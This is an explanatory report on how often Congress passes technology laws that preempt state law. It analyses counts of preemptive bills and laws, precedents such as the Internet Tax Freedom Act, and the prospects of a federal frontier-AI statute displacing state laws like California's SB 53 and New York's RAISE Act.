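# How often Congress passes technology laws that override state law, and the odds of a federal frontier-AI statute

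## Preemption, the path of a bill and the ways it can end

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can regulate the same conduct by the same company. When their laws conflict, federal law prevails, and Congress can also bar states from setting stricter rules than its own. Lawyers call this displacement of state law "preemption." It became a subject of debate for artificial intelligence in 2025, when states were starting to pass laws on the developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at the time), while the White House and some members of Congress wanted a single national framework, or at least a pause in state rulemaking.

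How often Congress passes technology laws that override state law depends first on what is counted. So does what the record implies for a frontier-AI statute, meaning an act of Congress that places binding safety duties on frontier-AI developers. Suppose the House attaches a ban on state AI laws to a spending bill, the Senate removes the ban, and the president signs the rest. Someone counting bills would record a success, while someone counting bans would record a failure. Someone who checked a month before the Senate vote would record neither, because the bill was still pending. Their success rates could differ widely even though none of them had made a mistake.

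### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides the Supreme Court's preemption cases into express and implied. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute what states may not do. In implied preemption, judges infer the limits on states from a statute's structure and purpose, even if the statute doesn't mention the states.

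Judges draw that inference when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state rules, as the Court has held for nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. They also draw it when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. They can do so even when the federal statute has a savings clause, a provision listing state laws that a preemption clause leaves untouched. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver hurt in a car without an airbag sued the maker under local injury law. The federal car-safety statute had a savings clause, and its preemption clause did not reach such suits. The Court still blocked the suit because it conflicted with a federal standard that let makers choose among safety devices.

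A statute that passes with its preemption clause deleted may still displace some state law once courts interpret it, and nobody can say how much on the day the president signs it. This makes it hard to count bills by their preemptive effect. It is more practical to classify them by their text, so "preemption" without an adjective here means preemption by express words.

Judges also have to interpret express clauses. The Court has given some stock phrases settled meanings. For example, a ban on state laws "related to" a subject reaches further than a ban on requirements that differ from the federal ones. In doubtful cases, judges used to presume that federal law did not override state law "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". In 2016 the Court dropped that presumption for express clauses. Lobbyists fight over single nouns partly because anyone drafting an AI bill now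 has to expect courts to take its wording at face value.

The arguments over preemption are old. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters want uniform rules for national markets and trust the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value state experiments, think state officials answer more directly to voters, and argue that state courts compensate people whom federal rules overlook. The White House applied the uniformity argument to AI in its March 2026 legislative recommendations, which called for a light national framework that would override burdensome state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, defends state experiments. The heaviest state proposals failed, while lighter ones that mirrored industry practice became law. CSIS suggests that letting this process continue could bring a federal statute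 sooner, though that is conjecture.

### Ceilings, floors and other forms

A hypothetical rule can show how preemption clauses differ. Suppose a federal bill requires developers to report any serious failure of their AI models to the Commerce Department within ten days. One state already requires such a report within three days, and another allows thirty.

| Form | Wording of the invented rule | Effect on the three-day state | Effect on the thirty-day state |
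|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | Developers must report within ten days. | Keeps its rule unless a court finds a conflict | Keeps its rule, but developers must still meet the ten days |
| Ceiling | Developers must report within ten days, and no state may demand more. | Loses its rule | Keeps a rule with no practical effect |
| Floor | Developers must report within ten days; states may demand more but not less. | Keeps its rule | Loses its rule |
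| Moratorium | For five years, no state may enforce a law on reporting AI failures. | Loses its rule for five years | Loses its rule for five years |
| Ceiling with a savings clause | Developers must report within ten days, and no state may demand more, but state fraud law stays in force. | Loses its rule, but can still sue a developer that lied to customers about a failure | Keeps its ineffective rule and its fraud law |
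| Funding condition | Developers must report within ten days; a state that demands more gets no federal AI grants. | Chooses between its rule and the money | Keeps its rule and the money |

A ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. A floor is a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force. The two texts in the table differ by a few words, but they would affect a national company differently. It would have one deadline under the ceiling, while under the floor it would have ten days in most of the country and three days in one state. The company would probably report within three days everywhere, since few firms would bother to run two reporting systems.

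Small changes in wording can also affect which state rules survive. Many federal statutes forbid any state requirement "in addition to, or different than" the federal one. A ceiling with that phrase would override the thirty-day rule as well, even though the rule burdens nobody.

A moratorium is a ban on state regulation of a subject for a fixed time, with or without federal rules in its place. The version in the table has no federal rules, so no reporting requirements would apply for five years. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in 2026, combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-policy think tank, says the ban exempted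 laws of general application and laws on what companies do with a model after its release. The Forum expected that a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be fairly easy to preserve, but that it would be much less clear whether the law survived if it also forced a developer to train the model differently.

A funding condition is not strictly preemption, because the state law stays valid and a state can keep it by forgoing the money. The executive branch has already tried to use such conditions without Congress. According to CSIS, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies limit discretionary AI funding for states whose rules might hinder the use of that funding, and an executive order of December 2025 outlined restrictions for states with "onerous AI laws". Agencies can set conditions only on money over which Congress has left them some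 choice, while Congress can attach conditions to far larger sums.

### From introduction to signature

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. It then goes to a committee with authority over the subject. For AI, that is usually Energy and Commerce in the House or Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the Senate. Most bills get no further. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and then a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. A bill that the committee approves and sends to its chamber is called a reported bill. Preemption can complicate this stage because a clause that affects lawsuits in state courts may bring in a second committee, such as Judiciary, whose chair must also be satisfied.

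In the House, the majority party's leaders control which bills reach the floor. For a contested bill, the Rules Committee sets the terms of debate and decides which amendments members may offer. The bill then needs a simple majority to pass. Bills with broad support can take a shorter route, called suspension of the rules, which allows no floor amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting.

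A simple majority passes a bill in the Senate too, but senators can keep debate open indefinitely, and closing it takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans began the 119th Congress, the two-year term that ends on 3 January 2027, with 53 seats. If all 53 supported a bill to override state AI laws, they would still need seven votes from outside their party, and those seven senators could demand concessions. The Senate also passes many minor bills by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but any senator can block that by objecting, and at least one will nearly always object to a bill that cancels the laws of large states.

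Both chambers must pass identical text. They agree on it through a conference committee of members from each chamber, or by sending amendments back and forth until one chamber accepts the other's version. Preemption clauses are easy to lose at this stage. A clause that the House insisted on but the Senate never voted for is an obvious thing to trade away.

The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the president does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and so cannot receive a veto message, in which case the bill fails.

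### Reconciliation and must-pass bills

Budget reconciliation is the main way to pass major legislation without 60 votes in the Senate. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The committees write the changes, and the budget committees combine them into one bill. Senate debate on that bill is limited to twenty hours, so senators can't filibuster it, and it needs only a simple majority to pass.

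The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator may object to a provision that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The Senate's parliamentarian advises whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision is removed from the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it, the same threshold that reconciliation is meant to avoid. A plain ban on state AI laws should fail this test because it doesn't change federal spending or revenue. A condition on federal funding has a better chance because withholding grants does change spending, so anyone who wants preemption in a reconciliation bill has good reason to write it that way.

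A must-pass bill is one that Congress can hardly let fail. The standard example is the annual defense authorization, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Government funding bills are another, because federal agencies close without them. Members attach unrelated measures to these bills as riders. A rider gets a place on the floor calendar, a deadline, and colleagues who hesitate to vote down a defense bill over one clause, though the bill still needs the same 60 votes to get through the Senate. But the managers of a defense bill want it to pass on time, and if a clause on state AI laws threatens that, their easiest remedy is to cut the clause.

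### Four endings and some hard cases

With the stages in view, one can say how a bill that carries a preemption clause ends.

- *Enacted intact*: the bill became law with a clause that still overrides stricter state rules.
- *Enacted stripped*: the bill became law after lawmakers removed the overriding clause or turned it into a floor.
- *Stalled*: the bill is still pending in the current Congress but is not advancing to the next stage.
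- *Dead*: members voted the bill down or dropped it, or its Congress ended before it became law.

These labels don't always fit real bills neatly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which then became law. The moratorium counts as "dead" and the budget bill as "enacted stripped." Both entries are correct, but adding them together would count the same episode twice, and quoting only the one that suits an argument would be misleading.

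When negotiators turn a ceiling into a floor, the whole bill counts as "enacted stripped", because the federal rules become law without overriding stricter state laws. A floor does displace weaker state rules, and a lawyer would call that preemption, but it gives the companies that lobby for a ceiling none of the relief they want from the strict states.

A ceiling that survives in reduced form is harder to classify. A ten-year ban on state laws might shrink to three years, or end up covering one type of state law instead of all. The clause still overrides some stricter rules, so the bill counts as enacted intact, though its sponsors may feel they lost most of what they wanted. The number of intact enactments is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often supporters of an override got the one they wanted.

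Every unpassed bill lapses when its Congress ends, and sponsors often reintroduce the same text a few weeks later under a new number. If a proposal fails in four Congresses and becomes law in the fifth, its success rate is 20% when counted per Congress and 100% when counted per proposal. Advocates prefer the per-proposal rate, and sceptics prefer the per-Congress rate. A forecast of whether a bill will pass by a given date needs the per-Congress rate, since the date falls within a particular Congress. The per-proposal rate helps estimate whether a repeatedly reintroduced proposal will eventually pass.

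Congress sometimes enacts the text of one bill as part of another. For example, a committee may report a bill that never gets a floor vote, and months later its wording appears in a defense authorization that the president signs. The official record of the original bill still shows that it was not enacted, so a count based on bill numbers would treat it as a failure. Tracking the text takes more work, but it is the only way to avoid missing laws that Congress passed as riders.

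Stalled bills often die because the Congress ends before they pass. For example, a bill that a committee reported in June 2026 and that has had no floor vote since is stalled on 5 December 2026. If nothing happens, it will be dead when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027, without anyone having voted against it or announced its end. Most bills that die run out of time in this way. A survey of the 119th Congress in December 2026 will therefore show many stalled bills and few dead ones, and a survey a month later will show the reverse. A final success rate can be calculated only for Congresses that have ended. The label "stalled" is still somewhat informative for the current Congress, because Congress does pass laws in the weeks after an election, often including must-pass bills.

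### The state laws at stake

A federal clause could displace the few state laws on frontier models, all of them recent. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, using closely related definitions. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They address the risk of a catastrophe, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Colorado has instead regulated software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

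- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, provides for incident reports to the state's emergency office and protects whistleblowers, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) sets out. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a state still settling how to apply it.
- New York's RAISE Act requires a published framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a filed statement of who owns the developer, under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.
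- Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and adds a yearly independent audit. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini dates most of it from 1 January 2027; the framework and audit duties follow a year later.
- Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, requires notice to consumers, an explanation of adverse decisions, correction of wrong data and human review on request, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

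In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start of Colorado's law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave the deadline as 1 January in *A view from DC*.

The invented ten-day rule resembles actual state law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, California gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. A federal ceiling copied from California's law would leave California's duties much as they are but remove the 72-hour deadlines and the Illinois audit. A federal floor copied from the same law would leave all three state laws in place and extend California's rules to the rest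 of the country.

A preemption clause limited to model development would probably not cover Colorado's statute, but the 2025 moratorium would have, because it named automated decision systems. States can also quickly change the laws that Congress is trying to preempt. Colorado's legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, and the governor signed it thirteen days later.

Public officials enforce the New York and Illinois statutes. Neither statute creates a private right of action, which would let individuals sue over violations. The maximum penalty in both states is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

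Both states also let developers follow certain federal rules in place of state ones, though Congress has not required this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a state agency to list federal laws or guidance whose reporting and audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the act's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the listed federal rules, and Illinois treats it as compliant to the extent that it meets them. If it breaks a listed rule, it also violates the Illinois law. New York's version covers only incident reports, and a developer that uses it must send the state a copy of each report it files with the federal government.

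## How often bills with preemption clauses become law

Most bills don't become law, whatever they contain. In each of the last three completed Congresses, members introduced about 15,000 bills, and roughly 270 to 370 of them, or around 2%, became law. The rate is low partly because introducing a bill takes a member almost no effort. Many sponsors want to please a constituency or take a public position, and don't expect even a hearing.

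The 2% also leaves out bills enacted as part of other bills, which political scientists call hitchhikers. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson compared the wording of bills and laws to identify hitchhikers, and found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own (*More Effective Than We Thought*, 2020). This matters a good deal when judging a senator's record but less when estimating an average bill's chances, since 96% of bills would still fail even if counting hitchhikers doubled the 2%.

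Counts of preemption clauses start later in the process, usually once a committee has approved the bill.

### After committee approval, 1999–2000

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, to check nearly every committee-approved bill for duties it would impose on state and local governments. CBO treats an explicit ban on state lawmaking as one such duty. *Preemptions in Federal Legislation in the 106th Congress* (Finlayson, Hall and Lex, 2001) used these reviews to count express preemptions in 1999 and 2000. It found 80 committee-approved bills and 23 laws that contained them, a ratio of about 29%.

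Strictly speaking, the 23 laws should not be divided by the 80 bills, because some of the laws did not come from those bills. Finlayson and colleagues list every bill and law in an appendix, so readers can check how much this matters.

The 80 entries include repeats because CBO often reviews several versions of a bill. An encryption bill that went through three House committees, for example, appears three times. Another entry is a draft on the privacy of health records that never had committee approval; a member had asked for an estimate of it. Removing the repeats and the draft leaves 69 bills. At least twelve of those duplicate another bill on the list, usually because the House and Senate each had a version. A looser reading of the one-line descriptions would merge several more, so the list contains between 50 and 57 separate proposals.

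The list of laws also has problems. Its 23 entries cover only 21 statutes, because one huge appropriations act appears three times, for clauses on commodity trading, student loans and Medicare. Eight of the 23 have no evident counterpart among the 80. Three of the eight were clauses in appropriations acts, which CBO does not routinely review for mandates. Another, which protected religious groups from local zoning rules, was probably missing because the 1995 act exempts bills that enforce constitutional rights. According to CBO's *Laws That Contain Mandates*, a clause can also escape review if its bill never goes through a committee or if members add the clause on the floor or in conference.

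Without those eight, 15 enacted preemptions remain from 50 to 57 proposals, a rate of 26% to 30%. The crude 29% is about right, but only because the errors in its numerator and denominator happen to cancel. The matching relies on titles and short descriptions, so it could have missed a clause that became law under another name. Three of the 15 became law as part of appropriations acts.

The 23 include some unusual clauses, such as one on soldiers' wills and one that let an amendment to the District of Columbia's charter take effect as soon as voters ratified it. At least one other, a 2000 federal standard for installing manufactured homes, sets only a minimum that states can exceed, so the 29% rate somewhat overstates how often Congress overrides stricter state rules.

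Finlayson and colleagues classed 14 of the 80 as technology bills in their summary, but their appendix gives that label to 15 entries, which cover twelve bills on eight subjects. They warn that their categories are somewhat arbitrary.

| State rules that the bills would have overridden | Bills | Law by the end of 2000? |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signatures and contracts | H.R. 1714, S. 761 | Yes |
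| Which jurisdiction may tax mobile calls | H.R. 4391, S. 1755 | Yes |
| Lenders' security interests in student loans | H.R. 4504 | Yes, inside an appropriations act |
| Encryption | H.R. 850, S. 798 | No |
| Protection of databases | H.R. 354, H.R. 1858 | No |
| Spam email | H.R. 3113 | No |
| Internet gambling | H.R. 3125 | No |
| Taxes on internet access | H.R. 3709 | No |

Congress passed laws on three of the eight subjects, or 38%. The rate is 25% if counted by bill (three of 12) and 20% if counted by entry (three of 15). Counting by subject is the most sensible, since a House bill and its Senate companion can produce only one law between them. But with only eight subjects, one more success or failure would have changed the rate by more than 12 percentage points. The student-loan case is also weak, because its match rests on the description alone and few people would call it a technology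 law.

### After passage by one chamber, 2001–2006

*Congressional Preemption of State Laws and Regulations* (2006), by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, covers only preemptive measures that had already passed the House or the Senate, between January 2001 and the end of May 2006. Of these 57 measures, 27 (47%) had become law. Some contained several preemption clauses, so the staff also counted individual provisions. Of the 73 provisions that had passed at least one chamber, 39 (53%) had become law.

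The staff worked for Representative Henry Waxman, a Democrat, and wanted to show that Republicans who had promised to return power to the states were taking it away. They therefore had a reason to find as many preemptions as they could, but less reason to distort the share that became law, since a long list of either laws or attempts would have served their argument. They began with lists from CBO, then searched the Congressional Record, asked committee staff, and consulted groups that had objected to preemption, such as the National Conference of State Legislatures. The companion *Database of Congressional Preemption of State Laws and Regulations* lists all 57 measures with their dates, so anyone can recount them.

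The partisan purpose shows more in the definition of preemption. The House Committee on Government Reform minority staff counted limits on state courts as preemption, including laws that only moved cases to federal court, and classified 27 of the 57 measures as such limits. CBO does not treat a right to move a lawsuit from state to federal court as preemption. The categories closest to a dispute over AI rules have fewer measures. Five of the 15 measures that overrode state health, safety or environmental rules had become law, as had five of the 10 that overrode consumer protections.

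The study also stopped in the middle of a Congress. Sorting the 57 measures by Congress shows how much that lowered the overall rate.

| Congress | Passed at least one chamber | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107th (2001–2002) | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 108th (2003–2004) | 22 | 11 | 50% |
| 109th (to 31 May 2006) | 22 | 8 | 36% |

In the two completed Congresses, 19 of 35 measures (54%) became law. The other 14 measures came from the 109th Congress, which had seven months left when the staff stopped counting, so the overall rate of 47% includes measures that were still pending.

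A measure's chances also depended on which chamber had passed it. The *Database of Congressional Preemption of State Laws and Regulations* shows that, of the 30 measures that had not become law, 28 had passed the House and only two the Senate. Of the 29 measures that passed the Senate, 27 became law, compared with 27 of the 55 that passed the House. Part of this gap arises because the Senate often votes last, on a text that the House has already accepted, so its approval can amount to final passage. The difference still matters for forecasting, because only about half of the measures that passed the House in those years became law.

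The staff counted a reintroduced bill again in every new Congress. The House passed two spyware bills in 2004 and again in 2005, and these account for four of the 30 failures. A bill moving large class-action lawsuits into federal court failed in two Congresses and became law in a third. Counting each proposal only once leaves about 45, of which 26 (58%) had become law. Some proposals that CBO listed as failures for 1999–2000 are successes in the staff's count, because Congress overrode state rules on electric bicycles and interstate limousine services in 2002 and state spam laws in 2003. In the 106th Congress, a Senate committee approved a bill to override state food-labeling laws. The House passed a broader version in March 2006, but it was still not law when the staff finished.

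Seven of the 57 measures concerned internet services, email or spyware, and two of those became law, one on spam and the other on internet taxes. Counting each spyware bill only once changes the figure to two out of five. These numbers are too small to show whether technology bills become law more or less often than other bills.

The study leaves out preemptive bills that never passed either chamber. In May 2006, for example, Senate filibusters blocked three health bills that would have overridden state insurance or malpractice law. A House committee had also just approved a bill that would have displaced laws in at least 22 states requiring financial institutions to disclose the loss of personal data. None of these four bills is among the 57. Adding such cases would lower the success rate, perhaps by a lot.

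### Clauses removed before a bill became law

The 29% and 47% figures do not measure how often Congress passes a bill after cutting its preemption clause. The minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform recorded the information needed to estimate this, listing separately, as failures, any preemptive provisions that one chamber passed but the final law lacked.

Three bills that became law lost clauses in this way.

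- The energy act of 2005 lost four, all removed in conference with the Senate. They would have shielded makers of a gasoline additive from lawsuits over polluted groundwater, displaced state efficiency standards for ceiling fans, limited state enforcement against leaking fuel tanks in rural areas, and weakened the states' say over energy projects on their coasts.
- An appropriations act for 2006 lost a clause, added on the House floor, that would have stopped the District of Columbia from enforcing its rule on storing guns at home.
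- The defense authorization for 2003 lost a clause exempting a toll road through a Marine base from California's environmental, transportation and safety laws.

Of the 45 preemption clauses that had passed at least one chamber and whose bills were enacted, 39 became law and Congress removed six, or about 13%. The other 28 clauses that did not become law were in bills that failed or were still pending. In this period, a preemption clause that had passed one chamber was far more likely to fail along with its bill than to be cut from a bill that became law.

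The 13% figure is almost certainly too low as an estimate of how often Congress removes preemption clauses. It leaves out clauses that members deleted in committee or bargained away before any floor vote, as well as limits on state law that negotiators weakened. The ban on state AI laws that the Senate struck from the 2025 budget bill would have counted, because the House had already passed it.

The energy act is also hard to classify as either "enacted intact" or "enacted stripped," because it lost four overriding clauses but kept three others, on power lines, natural-gas terminals and motor fuels. For a large bill with several such clauses, it makes more sense to follow each clause separately than to give the whole bill one label, especially if opponents care about only one of the clauses.

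### Later counts and longer inventories

CBO repeated its count for the 111th Congress (2009–2010). CBO (2011) found preemptions in 57 of its reviews (the match with the 57 measures in the earlier study is a coincidence). It also counted 25 enacted preemptions, the most of any Congress in the previous ten years. The ratio is 44%, up from 29% a decade earlier. Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House and passed large laws on health insurance and consumer finance, which may explain some of the rise. But as with the earlier ratio, the enacted preemptions may not all have come from the reviews CBO counted.

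Congress wrote the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 to make it harder to impose costs on states without paying for them. Members can invoke its rules against a bill whose mandates exceed a cost threshold. Preemption rarely triggers these rules, because forbidding a state to regulate usually costs it little or nothing. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that none of the 23 preemptions enacted in 1999–2000 or the 25 enacted in 2009–2010 exceeded the threshold.

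For later years, CBO's annual summaries count every kind of mandate on state, local and tribal governments, not only preemptions. CBO found such mandates in 39 of the 437 bills it reviewed in 2013 and in 3 of the 72 laws enacted that year. In 2014, it found them in 47 of 539 bills and in 16 laws. The totals for the 113th Congress are 19 laws and 86 bills, a ratio of 22%. Preemptions have often made up about half of such mandates, but they may not have become law at the same rate as the rest. The most recent ratio for preemptions alone therefore comes from a Congress that ended almost sixteen years ago. Since then, party-line voting has increased and Congress has put more of its work into very large bills, so the old rates may no longer apply.

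The longest record is *Federal Statutory Preemption of State and Local Authority* (1992), a report by the U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations. It lists about 439 significant preemption statutes since 1789. Congress had enacted 233 of them, more than half, since 1969. Joseph Zimmerman, a political scientist and one of the inventory's two principal investigators, later put the total at over 700.

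An inventory of laws doesn't count the bills that failed, so it can't give a success rate, but it does show volume. The 233 statutes average about 20 per Congress, close to CBO's figures of 23 and 25. The Waxman list has only 8 and 11 for the two Congresses it covers in full, despite its broader definition, but it probably missed some minor laws. It omits a 2001 act that extended the ban on internet-access taxes for two years. This evidence suggests that Congress routinely overrides state law.

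The 439 laws counted by the U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations include many floors, which permit stricter state rules. The total therefore doesn't show how many were ceilings, which forbid stricter rules, or that Congress readily enacts them. The commission found that floors had become more common since 1965 and had affected relations with the states more than outright displacement had. It also warned that an accurate count is difficult because Congress often buries preemptions in omnibus bills.

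### Applying the rates to a new bill

The 29% figure applies to bills that a committee had already approved, and the 47% figure applies to measures that had already passed a chamber. A newly introduced bill has done neither. If, for illustration, one in ten such bills won committee approval and 29% of those became law, a new bill's chance would be about 3%, not much better than that of bills in general. The actual share winning approval would depend heavily on who sponsors the bill and whether the committee's chair wants it.

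The 29% figure already covers every step from committee approval to the president's signature, including passage by each chamber, so multiplying it by 47% would count some of the obstacles twice. The two figures come from different Congresses and are based on different definitions of preemption, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many bills fail between committee and the floor.

A bill's official progress can also understate its chances of becoming law. About a third of the enacted preemptions on CBO's list for 1999–2000 had no evident earlier version among the committee-approved bills.

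Bills with preemption clauses seem to become law less often than other bills, based on figures from Finlayson and colleagues. They made up just over 6% of the bills that committees approved in the 106th Congress, but less than 4% of the 580 laws enacted. For bills without such clauses, dividing the number of laws by the number of CBO reviews gives a success rate of nearly half, compared with 29% for bills with them.

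That comparison is biased against preemptive bills because Congress passes many laws that name post offices, transfer parcels of land or extend an existing program for a year, and hardly anyone opposes them. The figures also have the counting problems described above, with repeated reviews in the denominator and unreviewed laws in the numerator. A fair test would compare bills at the same stage, on similar subjects and with similar opposition, and would track whether their text became law through other bills. Even then, the effect of the preemption clause would be hard to isolate. Sponsors tend to put preemption in bills that set national rules for an industry, and many of those bills would have powerful opponents without it.

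## Technology laws that Congress has enacted, with and without preemption

The laws that passed show what kind of override Congress accepts and what it leaves to the states in return, which a success rate can't show.

*US federal privacy preemption part 1*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, traces how federal privacy laws have treated stricter state laws. Its author, Peter Swire, is a law professor who worked on medical and financial privacy in the Clinton administration. The table below draws on that history and adds the best-known federal laws on internet taxes, electronic signatures, genetic information, intimate images and stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar).

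| Year | Subject | Effect on stricter state rules | Earlier state action | First bill to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Electronic communications | Stay in force | Many wiretapping laws, some stricter | About 1 year |
| 1988 | Video rental records | Stay in force | A few laws | About 1 year |
| 1996 | Credit reporting | Barred on listed topics until 2004 | Stricter laws in several states | About 6 years |
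| 1996 | Health records | Stay in force | Uneven protection in most states | About 1 year |
| 1998 | Taxes on internet access | Barred for three years; existing taxes exempt | 13 states taxed access | 19 months |
| 1998 | Children's online privacy | Barred if "inconsistent" | Almost none | 3 months |
| 1999 | Financial privacy | Stay in force | Some laws | 10 months |
| 2000 | Electronic signatures | Barred, with an exception for a uniform state act | Laws in most states, on differing models | 15 months |
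| 2003 | Credit reporting | 1996 bars become permanent; new ones added | New California law on financial privacy | Under 1 year |
| 2003 | Commercial email | Barred, except rules against deception | Laws in more than 30 states | 6½ years |
| 2008 | Genetic discrimination | Stay in force | Laws in most states | 12 years |
| 2016 | Taxes on internet access | Barred permanently | 7 states still taxed access | More than 12 years |
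| 2025 | Non-consensual intimate images | No clause | Laws in nearly every state | 11 months |
| 2025 | Stablecoins | State licensing barred for federally approved issuers | Most issuers worked under state licenses | 4½ years |

The 14 laws cover 12 subjects. Congress barred at least some stricter state rules on five subjects and none on six. Children's privacy could be classified either way.

The table lists prominent laws and isn't a sample, so its split between laws with and without preemption can't serve as a base rate. The most important omission is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields websites from liability for what their users post and overrides inconsistent state laws. The table also omits telephone and wireless regulation, copyright, and the 1999 limits on lawsuits over year-2000 computer failures, most of which would add to the preemptive count.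 It leaves out six of the older privacy laws that Swire classes as allowing stricter state rules, on subjects such as lie-detector tests and drivers' records. It probably also misses minor clauses of both kinds in large acts.

The times in the last column are also approximate. They start from the earliest bill with recognizably the same aim, and counting looser forerunners would lengthen several of them. Nine of the 14 laws took less than two years, and the other five took between four and 13 years. Four of those five contained an override. The list leaves out proposals that have not yet passed, so a new bill's expected wait is longer than these figures suggest.

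### Internet taxes: a moratorium that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is the closest precedent for a moratorium on state AI laws, because it blocked state action and put no federal rules in its place. For three years, it barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access or "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on online commerce. A tax is discriminatory if, for example, it applies to a book bought online but not to the same book bought in a shop.

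Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act because it was worried about what thousands of state and local tax authorities might do next, not because of any single state law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) cites a Senate committee report expressing hope for a fair and uniform tax scheme, and describes the fear that a patchwork of "unpredictable and overly burdensome" taxes would slow the internet's growth. The sponsors introduced their bills in March 1997, and Congress enacted the act's tax moratorium in October 1998 as part of a large appropriations act.

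The states kept much of their power to tax. Those that already taxed internet access could continue, and 13 did. States could also apply ordinary sales taxes to goods sold online, provided they treated them like goods sold offline. The ban also had an end date, so its critics could fight it again every few years.

Congress changed the ban's terms when it came up for renewal but never ended it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* counts eight temporary extensions. The 2004 extension brought broadband over telephone lines under the ban and removed internet telephony from it, so states could tax calls. The 2007 extension withdrew the exemption from states that had since repealed their taxes. Congress often renewed the ban late. According to the dates printed with the text of U.S. Congress' *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), the first extension became law on 28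 November 2001, after the original ban had expired in October. The next ban expired on 1 November 2003, and Congress took 13 months to renew it. In 2007, Congress renewed the ban one day before the deadline.

The House passed a permanent ban on state and local taxes on internet access in 2003, but the Senate preferred to keep the ban temporary. From 2014 on, Congress included every temporary extension in a spending bill, and one extension lasted 11 days. Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016 as part of a trade enforcement bill, which the Senate passed 75–20, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Congress enacts permanent ban on state and local internet taxes* (2016). Seven states were still taxing access then, collecting a combined $563 million a year, and Congress gave them until 30 June 2020 to stop.

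The 1998 act's three-year pause on new state taxes lasted more than 17 years and then became permanent. Anyone offered a "temporary" ban on state AI laws could reasonably cite this precedent. But the comparison is limited, because the 1998 act applied only to taxes and let states that already had them keep them, while the 2025 AI moratorium covered regulation and would have suspended existing laws.

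State courts have mostly read the tax ban narrowly. In 2019 an Illinois appeals court let Chicago extend its 9% amusement tax to streaming services. The challengers objected that the city taxed jukeboxes and pinball machines differently, but the court distinguished them on the ground that people stream at home and play pinball in public. An exception came in 2013, when the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a state law that made retailers collect tax on sales made through links on affiliates' websites, because no such duty applied to print or broadcast promotions.

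The act's constitutionality is also disputed. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. Some scholars think the same reasoning would invalidate the act's tax ban. Others think the ban is ordinary preemption, since it gives private parties a right to be free of certain taxes. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could adopt the second reading but doesn't treat the question as settled. A federal ban on state AI laws that included no federal rules would invite a similar challenge.

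### Electronic signatures: an override that states could opt out of

By the late 1990s most states had passed some law on electronic signatures, but the laws differed. Utah's 1995 law was built around one cryptographic method. Some other states accepted almost any electronic mark, while others accepted only signatures on documents filed with the government. A bank with customers in every state couldn't be sure that a contract signed online would be enforceable in all of them.

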